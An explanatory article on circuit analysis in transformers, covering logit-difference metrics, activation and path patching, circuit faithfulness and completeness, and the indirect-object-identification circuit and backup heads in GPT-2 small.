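# Choosing a metric, a dataset and units when tracing a behaviour inside a transformer

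## The model as a graph, and what a patch measures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain a neural network's outputs by working out the computation inside it. Much of their work concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A language model does many things at once, so researchers usually study one behaviour (or task) at a time. A behaviour is a regular pattern in the model's outputs, such as finishing a sentence with the right person's name. Researchers try to find its circuit, the subset of the model's parts and connections that produces the pattern.

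Before running an experiment, researchers choose prompts that bring out the behaviour, a metric for how strongly an output shows it, and the parts of the model to treat as single units. They then intervene on those units and measure how the metric changes. Different initial choices can change which units appear to matter, so it helps to know exactly what the metric is and how the intervention affects it.

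### Inside a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then gives every token in that vocabulary a raw score as the possible next token. This score is the logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Adding 1 to every logit leaves every probability as it was, so a single logit means little by itself. The gap between two logits does have a fixed meaning:

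logit(a) − logit(b) = ln( p(a) / p(b) )

The correct continuation of the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary". If the logit of "Mary" exceeds the logit of "John" by 3.0, the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since *e*³ is about 20. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Many circuit studies use it as their metric, the measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour.

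*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer turns tokens into logits. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each attention or MLP layer takes the current vector at a token position as input and adds its result to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into logits. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears often in this literature because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

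Attention heads move information between token positions. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. A head computes a value vector from the residual stream at each position up to and including the current one. It averages these vectors, with weights that come from comparing a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each of those positions. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the weights, which determine where the information comes from, are separable from the value and output matrices, which determine what information the head moves. An MLP layer is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. So in the example, "Mary" can influence the prediction after "to" only if a head or chain of heads carries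 information about the name to that position.

All this adding has a convenient consequence for the logit difference. Write *x* for the final vector at the last position, and *u*(Mary) and *u*(John) for the vectors that the unembedding uses to score the two names. Then

logit difference = ( *u*(Mary) − *u*(John) ) · *x*

and since *x* is a sum, the logit difference is a sum too, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the sentence above, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other parts contribute. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how probable "Mary" already was. The picture is slightly idealised, because an operation known as layer normalisation rescales the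 vector before each layer and before the unembedding, and the terms add up only once that scale is fixed.

### From a sum to a graph

The input to a layer is also a sum. A head in the tenth layer receives a vector that includes, as separate terms, the outputs of every head and MLP layer below it. Elhage and colleagues express this with "virtual weights", the product of an early part's output matrix and a later part's input matrix. This product shows how much of the early part's output the later part picks up, however many layers lie between them.

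This is why researchers can draw the model as a graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph with no loops, whose units (or nodes) are parts such as heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each unit to every later unit that takes in its output. The paper's graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subset of these units and edges, usually a very small one.

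The graph has to match the model's computation, but more than one graph can do so. Researchers can split a head into its query, key and value inputs, split an MLP layer into neurons, or draw a separate copy of each unit for every token position. Some replace neurons with features, which are directions in activation space, usually learned by an auxiliary network, that ideally represent one concept each. What counts as a direct effect also depends on the level of detail. Suppose unit B affects the output both directly and through unit A. If a coarser graph merges A and B into one unit, it no longer separates those two effects.

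### The process

Conmy and colleagues looked at how earlier studies had found their circuits and saw much the same routine in each:

1. Observe a behaviour, put together a dataset that reproduces it, and choose a metric.
2. Decide on the level of detail, which fixes the graph.
3. Patch units and edges over and over, removing those that turn out not to matter.

What remains is the candidate circuit. Researchers form and test hypotheses about the role of each unit in it, and repeat the steps with a slightly different dataset or with finer or coarser units until they are satisfied with the explanation. The "dataset" here is a collection of prompts that elicit the behaviour, not data used to train the model.

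Researchers prefer narrow tasks because a vaguely defined behaviour probably mixes several algorithms, which would make the resulting circuit hard to read. They have explained the outputs of some very small networks on every input of the kind those networks were trained on, but Conmy and colleagues judged this intractable for language models in 2023. The choice of metric depends on the task. If a text has mentioned "Vernon Dursley" and now reads "Petunia Durs", the only correct next token is "ley", so its negative log-probability is a sensible metric. When many answers are acceptable, a study may instead use the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

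Patching, the third step, takes most of the labour. Researchers typically start at the output, find which edges into it matter, and then do the same for the units that those edges come from. Conmy and colleagues later automated this search.

### One patch, three runs

Activation patching replaces a unit's activation (the vector it outputs) in one run of the model with its activation from another run. A researcher can use it to test whether a particular head matters. The method requires a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, as the example about John, Mary and the milk does. The corrupted prompt changes the information that drives the answer. In this example, the second sentence now starts with "Mary", so the right continuation is "John".

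In the first run the model processes the clean prompt. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", comes out at 3.0, and the researcher saves the head's activation. The second run uses the corrupted prompt and gives −3.0, because the model now favours "John" by the same margin. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but at the chosen head the researcher overwrites the activation with the one from the clean run and lets the later layers recompute. Say that the logit difference is now 1.5. The two unpatched runs lie 6.0 apart, and the patch has covered 4.5 of that distance:

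restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.75

A share of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a share of 1 means it restored the full clean score. Researchers average this share over many prompt pairs and repeat the patch for every unit of interest.

The shares for different units need not add up to 1. A late head's clean activation already reflects what earlier heads contributed to it, so an early head and a late head that depends on it can both score highly for the same piece of information. A share of 0.5 is a reason to check the two logits separately, because a patch that only disrupts the prediction and leaves both names with equal logits would also bring the logit difference to 0, giving a share of 0.5.

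Some studies report the raw change and skip the division. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it as an indirect effect:

indirect effect = m( clean prompt | do(a = a′) ) − m( clean prompt )

Here m is the metric, a is the unit's activation, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and "do" means the researcher sets the activation instead of letting the model compute it.

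A patch can only reveal units that process the difference between the two prompts, because whatever the prompts share stays the same when activations are swapped. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original prompt would locate the parts that track the language of the text. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters for finer distinctions. In the milk example, the corrupted prompt changes both who receives the milk and whether that person's name came first or second in the opening sentence. If it instead opened with "Mary and John" and continued with "Mary", the recipient would be John, whose name would come second, just as Mary's does in the clean prompt. A head that carried only the position of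 the name would show an effect with the first corrupted prompt but not with this one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the altered input largely defines the task.

The operation is older than its current name. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly and also cause a side effect that patients treat with aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, treated the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2 models as the intermediate variables. They gave a model the words "The nurse said that", set one neuron to the value it takes when the sentence has "man"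 instead of "nurse", and measured how much the probability of "he" changed relative to "she". Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the same kind of swap, which they called an interchange intervention, to test what a location in a network encodes. If a network that adds three numbers stores the sum of the first two at some location, then replacing the value there during a run on 1, 2 and 3 with the value from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

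### Noising and denoising

The patch in the milk example put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that the two methods can pick out different units.

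Suppose units A and B feed unit C, and only C feeds the output. All three are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted prompt. C could be an AND gate, which switches on only when A and B are both on, or an OR gate, which switches on when at least one of them is on.

| Gate | Direction | Patch A or B alone | Patch C | Units missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour breaks | None |
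| AND | Denoising | No effect | Behaviour returns | A and B |
| OR | Noising | No effect | Behaviour breaks | A and B |
| OR | Denoising | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns | None |

Noising damages one unit in a model that otherwise works, while denoising repairs one unit in a model that otherwise fails. Each input to the AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, so repairing A has no effect while B is still corrupted. Each input to the OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, so damaging A has no effect while B is still clean.

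A second toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how this works across layers. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising one unit at a time identifies only the neuron, since its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. A successful denoising test therefore shows that the patched units form a cross-section of the circuit, through which all the relevant information passes, but it doesn't identify the components upstream.

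OR gates occur in real models. Some heads contribute little to a task until another head fails, and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so noising the original head would show only the remaining 0.3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) formalise the gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and include an ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute separately. They argue that noising fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but recovers OR gates only in part or not at all, while denoising fully recovers OR and ADDER gates but recovers AND gates only in part or not at all. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so on this account published circuits will tend to omit some of the model's parallel routes. Running both noising and denoising is an easy precaution, and any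 difference between their results gives evidence about how the units combine.

### Ablation and path patching

Ablation removes a unit's information from a run. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation, which is the same as noising, sets it to its value on another prompt.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling remove different things. Zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, and zeroing a head also deletes any constant part of its output that later layers depend on. An average keeps whatever is common to all the prompts, for instance that a person's name is due next, and blurs what distinguishes one prompt from another. Resampling replaces the right information with specific but wrong information. In the milk example, mean ablation of everything that carries the names would tend to give John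 and Mary similar probabilities, while resampling would shift the output towards John. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, and cite the argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from any activations it could produce. The output may then change because later layers receive unusual input, and not because the information was lost.

All of these interventions change the input of every later unit that takes in the patched one. They can therefore give similar results whether unit A affects the output only through unit B, or affects it directly while B boosts or dampens A's signal. Path patching distinguishes these cases by letting a unit's changed output reach only chosen later units. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe the procedure for a sender head and a set of receivers. They save the activations from an original prompt and an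 altered one. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender set to its altered value and every other head frozen at its original value, and record what the receivers would have computed. In a final run on the original prompt, they set only the receivers to those values and measure the logit difference.

The freezing blocks any route that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open because the procedure recomputes those layers, so "direct" here means without an intermediate head. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later generalised the technique into a formal way of stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located in a network.

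### Scoring a whole circuit

Single patches produce a list of units that seem to matter. To find out whether the list is enough, researchers run the circuit alone: they leave its units intact, ablate everything else and look at how much of the score survives. The usual measure is faithfulness, which Marks and colleagues define as

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

where m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the full model's score, and m(∅) is the score of the empty circuit, with every unit ablated. Under mean ablation the empty circuit represents a model that has information about the task in general but none about the particular prompt. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than this floor, and a value of 1 means that it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues had used the plain difference between the two scores. The ratio remains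 in use, for instance in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1 because some units work against the behaviour. For example, a model might have an empty-circuit score of 0 and four heads that contribute 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and −1.0 to the logit difference, so the full model scores 3.0. A circuit of the three helpful heads scores 4.0, for a faithfulness of 1.33, because it leaves out the head that lowers the score. The harmful head alone has a faithfulness of −0.33. The first two heads together score 3.0, for a faithfulness of 1, even though that circuit omits half of the heads involved.

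In real models the contributions also interact, since ablating one unit changes the input to later units, and the scores can be much further from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in the small Pythia-70m and 0.07 for another in the larger Gemma-2-2b. Mueller and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance the best and worst attainable scores for a realistic network. They also found that studies used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some researchers wanted to find the parts that improve performance, so a higher score is better. Others wanted to find every part with an effect, helpful or harmful, so the target is 1 and a score of 1.33 is an error of 0.33.

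Parallel routes also cause problems here. If two routes meet in an OR gate, either one alone reproduces the full score, so a search that favours small circuits may discard the other. Many studies therefore add a completeness test, in which they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the circuit is perfect, it scores 1 when run alone and the rest of the model scores 0 on the same scale.

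## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: tracing a behaviour back from the output

The sentence about John, Mary and the milk is an example of a task called indirect object identification. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", John is the subject of the second sentence and Mary is the indirect object, so the model should name Mary. A model could solve every prompt of this kind by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues asked whether GPT-2 small follows a similar procedure, and which of its 144 attention heads perform each part of it.

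### Two sets of prompts

The dataset comes from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Wang and colleagues filled them in from a list of 100 English first names and with common words for places and objects. They also used each template with the first two names swapped. Every word they inserted is a single token, so each token position plays the same role in all prompts from one template.

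A second set, the reference set, uses the same templates with three unrelated names, for example "Alice and Bob went to the store. Charlie gave a bottle of milk to". It supplies the averages for mean ablation and the altered activations for path patching.

The two-name prompts would have been a poor source of averages because the name that opens the second sentence always repeats an earlier one. Suppose a head outputs a signal meaning "this name has occurred before". Its average over those prompts would contain the signal at full strength, so replacing the head's output with that average would leave the signal in place. No name repeats in the three-name set, so the average there lacks the signal but still carries the grammar of the sentence. Wang and colleagues averaged within each template to keep the grammar intact, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

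### What the metric leaves out

Across 100,000 two-name prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts, but its mean probability is only 49%. Since the wrong name is usually much less likely, roughly half of the probability must go to tokens that are neither name, such as "the" or "her".

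The logit difference doesn't measure that other half. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an advantage here, because it leaves out any part of the model that only affects whether the next token is a name. The resulting circuit then explains the choice between two names and not the whole prediction. They also warn against tracing a circuit with accuracy, which changes only if patching a unit pushes the answer over a threshold. Losing one helpful head might reduce the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5 on a prompt where the model still picks the right name.

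Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report a much lower success rate for the same model, 79.7% on 300 prompts. This could be partly because they let the model continue the sentence and counted a success only if the first word was the indirect object's name. If the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 1%, the logit difference is 3.56, strongly in favour of "Mary", but the prompt counts as a failure.

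The prompts differ as well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight objects, and the model failed 42 of the 45 prompts that contained one of them, "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. Leaving out the keys raises the success rate from 79.7% to 92.5%, which closes about 13 points of the 20-point gap to 99.3%. The remaining 7 points could come from the scoring rule, the templates or the other objects.

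The 13 points can't be attributed to the prompts alone, because the metrics also differ. On "John gave the keys to", the model could fail by predicting "John", which would also show up in the logit difference, or by predicting a word such as "the", which would not. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report which words the model produced instead. Comparing the logits of the two names on their 300 prompts would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the metric. They describe their rate as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in the 2022 paper comes from comparing two names, not from counting exact matches. They also say that their objects come from the 2022 lists, although the 2022 templates introduce the object with "a", which does not fit "the keys".

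The effect of the keys held up on new prompts generated with other random seeds. The failure rate on prompts with keys ranged from 75% to 93%, and overall accuracy from 79.7% to 85.7%. The cause of the effect is unclear. The feature that best distinguished failures from successes is labelled "cryptographic keys", but removing it from the residual stream at one layer did not improve accuracy on the prompts with keys, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

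### Working back from the logits

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads of seven types. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero, and the positions refer to the milk sentence.

| Type | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
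| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final token | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Signals where the first "John" is |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Passes on which token came before |
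| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final token | Varies | Contributes more when the name movers are ablated |

*Interpretability in the Wild* starts at the output and works backwards, using path patching to insert activations from three-name prompts into runs on the matching two-name prompts. At each step it records the change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs.

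The researchers first used the logits as the receivers. Patching the direct path from 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 at the final token lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Few other heads had much direct effect. A drop shows that a head raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" but not how it does so, so the researchers also examined the heads' attention and outputs. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

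To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed a copying score. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, which gives what the head would output if it attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads name movers. The two harmful heads scored 98% on the same test with the sign of their output reversed, against 12% for an average head. The researchers guessed that these two heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss from confident mistakes.

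The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on its queries and keys. "Mary" comes before the second "John", so the key at that position can't contain the fact that John is the repeated name. That information had to come through the query at the final token. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and patching them again lowered the logit difference.

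The researchers also measured the name movers' attention. When they patched all four heads at once, attention to the first "John" rose and attention to "Mary" fell. So in the intact model, the four heads keep the name movers' attention away from the subject, which is why the researchers called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend internal metrics like this one for finding the part of a circuit that controls a particular head.

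### Separating position from name

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so they could be passing on either the name itself (in effect, "avoid John") or a position (in effect, "avoid the place where the repeated name first occurred"). In the original prompt both point to the same token, so Wang and colleagues built datasets in which they point to different tokens.

Replacing both names with random ones keeps the repeated name's position but makes its identity irrelevant. Swapping the first two names keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves its first mention to the other position. Starting the second sentence with "Mary" changes both the repeated name and the position of its first mention. Combining these changes gives six versions. For each version, the researchers ran the model on the changed prompts and saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. They then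 inserted those outputs into a run on the original prompts and measured the logit difference in favour of the original indirect object.

| Prompt that supplied the S-inhibition outputs | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
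| Mary and John … John | Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Alice | Unrelated | Reversed | −1.96 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position is enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing only the name halves the score but leaves "Mary" ahead. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

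Each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when unrelated. By this estimate, position affects the score more than twice as much as the name does. The position appears to be relative, because adding words before the sentence without changing the distance between the two mentions of the subject left the score almost unchanged (3.57, against 3.56 before patching).

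The researchers patched whole head outputs here and let all later heads recompute. They did not use path patching because later name movers respond to earlier ones, and freezing the later ones would have hidden those interactions.

### Duplicate-token and induction heads

The S-inhibition heads never attend directly to the first "John", so some earlier head must bring its position to the second "John", where they can read it. Four heads had a substantial effect under path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values, all of them active at the second "John". Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, attend back to the first "John". In sequences of random tokens, they also attended strongly from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence, which suggests that they detect any repeated token.

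The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token just after the first "John" ("and" in the milk sentence), as induction heads do. On text of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the logit of B as the next token. It relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which records at B's position that the token before was A. The induction head compares its own token, A, with these records to find B. Wang and colleagues looked for the previous token heads by patching into the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John", and found 2.2 and 4.11.

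"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the induction heads on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that most raised the logit of the correct next token. In the milk sentence, the circuit uses their output to indicate where the first "John" is, rather than to predict "and".

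Patching with the changed datasets confirmed that the duplicate-token and induction heads account for most of the position signal and almost none of the name signal. Replacing their outputs with those from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions lowered it less than 8% as much.

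A further search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clear. The circuit contains no MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues left all of them running in every test. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Each of the others matters little by itself, but ablating all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The MLP layers' contribution to the task remains unexplained.

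### What each corrupted prompt traces

The three-name reference set changes every fact about the names at once, so it suits a first search but can't distinguish between those facts. Heimersheim and Nanda list other ways to corrupt the milk sentence, whose clean prompt is "John and Mary … John", and the property each corruption traces.

| Corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice; John and Alice … John; Alice and Mary … Alice | The parts that carry the names themselves |
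| John and Mary … Mary | Name and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | Name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice; Alice and Mary … John | Facts specific to the task, such as that a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant parts together |

They describe the third row as changing the positions of the names while keeping each name's role. Their example, "Mary and John … John", fits that description because it moves the indirect object but keeps the same name in that role. The table follows both the description and the example.

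The choice of corruption could determine whether a researcher finds the duplicate-token and induction heads. The position signal from these heads changes with "John and Mary … Mary" but not with "Alice and Bob … Alice", so a researcher who used only the second corruption could conclude that the heads play no part in the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow corruptions when exploring, to narrow down what each unit tracks, and broad ones when testing a finished circuit, so that the test varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Wang and colleagues instead started their search with the broadest corruption and used narrow ones once they had found heads whose signals they wanted to separate.

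### Testing the circuit

With all other heads replaced by their averages, the 26 heads have a mean logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so they recover 87% of the full score. Wang and colleagues compared this with a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with unclear attention patterns, and found that it came within 0.1 of the full model. The smaller circuit scores better on this measure even though it omits two heads with large direct effects on the logits, so the researchers added two more criteria.

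The first is completeness. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, K any set of heads in the circuit, and F the mean logit difference. The circuit is complete if

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

is small for every choice of K. When K is empty, this is the faithfulness gap. When K is the whole circuit, it compares a model with every head ablated to a model that has lost only the circuit. The sets in between test whether the circuit and the model respond in the same way to the same damage. If a model has two parallel routes and the circuit contains only one, removing that route leaves the circuit with nothing while the model continues to work, and the gap is large.

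A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. Removing random sets, or all the heads of one type, produced small gaps, though the same two tests showed that the 13-head circuit was incomplete. The third method was a greedy search for the worst cases. At each step it drew ten random heads from the circuit and removed the one that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. The sets it found mixed several types of head (one consisted of 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), so it is hard to say what the circuit is missing. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in the 13-head circuit. The evidence that the 26-head circuit is complete is therefore fairly good for sets a researcher would think to remove, but poor for sets chosen to widen the gap.

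The other criterion is minimality, which requires that every head in the circuit do something. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the score noticeably:

| F(C without K and v) − F(C without K) |

The set K is needed because similar heads can compensate for each other. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scores 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 raises the score to 1.01. Every head passed the test, but the researchers set a low threshold of 1% of the full logit difference. With the best set they found for backup head 11.9, the score changed from 0.41 to 0.45.

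### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers to check that they had not missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads that now had a large direct effect. They kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another type, using an effect of 2% as the cut-off, and acknowledged that this choice was arbitrary.

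In the undamaged model, four of these eight heads behave like weak name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mostly to the subject. The damage also made both negative heads push less strongly against the right answer, and 10.7 even began to push towards it.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused these changes, because it switches off random parts of the network during training and so rewards redundancy. Dropout may encourage such compensation, but it can't be necessary, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top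 answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, and several late MLP layers that normally lower that logit lowered it less.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the evidence for self-repair from selected tasks to the whole range of text that models train on, and from whole layers to single heads. Self-repair still occurred, but it was incomplete and varied considerably between heads.

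Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name mover heads, and the logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that the backup heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backup heads' response supports the behaviour. The remaining logit difference was about 1.7, two-thirds of the original, so other parts of the model must also be making up for the loss.

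Gong and colleagues use this dependence to search for backups. They measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the normal model and once with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the normal model. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacks the backups reduces the gap between its response to losing the name movers and the full model's response from 0.47 to 0.24. The gap is 0.30 for the documented circuit, which includes the original backup heads. These figures cover only one choice of K and measure the change in score after removal, so they aren't comparable with the 3.09 from the greedy search.

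Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later heads don't switch on but oppose the name movers all the time, in proportion to the strength of their signal. On this account, an ablation that removes the signal also removes the opposition, and the result looks like a repair.

A single ablation can't distinguish a switch from a proportional response, so they varied the signal in steps. At a dose of 1, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have their normal activations. At −1, they have the activations from the same prompt with the two names exchanged, and at 0 they are halfway between. The researchers chose ten heads with known roles in the task, all in the two layers above. At each dose they measured how much each of these heads contributed to the logit difference, and fitted a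 straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A negative slope means the head contributes more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakens. Seven of the ten heads fit a line with a negative slope, and two others had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last, the negative head 11.10, had a curved response, which became linear once the researchers controlled 10.7 as well as the name movers.

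Head 10.7 has a slope of −0.89, so lowering the dose from 1 to 0 raises its contribution by 0.89, while the steepest slope among the backup heads is −0.13. This suggests that much of the apparent repair comes from this negative head suppressing less, and a smaller part from the backup heads contributing more. That would also help explain why so much of the score survived when Gong and colleagues held the backup heads fixed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, earlier work had found that 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If so, removing the name movers leaves it with less to suppress.

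They tested only ten heads on this task, and they checked the fitted lines at doses between those used for the fit, so other smooth curves might fit as well. The result also depends partly on the undamaged run. Without it, two of the seven heads no longer pass the test, and one earlier head that the name movers cannot affect does pass. Still, a gradual response agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads' contribution grew with each name mover they removed.

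### When both names repeat

The circuit identifies the subject because its name occurs twice, so it should perform worse when the indirect object's name also occurs twice. As a final test, Wang and colleagues checked this prediction by adding a short sentence about the indirect object to their templates. In the milk example, "Mary had a good day" would come between the two original sentences. As a control, they added the same sentence with the subject's name instead ("John had a good day").

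| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject's name once more | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Indirect object's name once more | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra sentence alone does not lower the score, since the control prompts score slightly higher than the originals. Repeating the indirect object's name makes the wrong name score higher than the right one in nearly a quarter of prompts, as one would expect from the circuit. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

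The right name still scores higher than the wrong one in about 77% of the harder prompts. The three-step procedure does not explain this, because discarding every repeated name would leave no name to output. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John" in these prompts. Neither of their datasets contains such a prompt, so the circuit they found accounts only for prompts in which exactly one name repeats.

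## One attention head on narrow and on broad text

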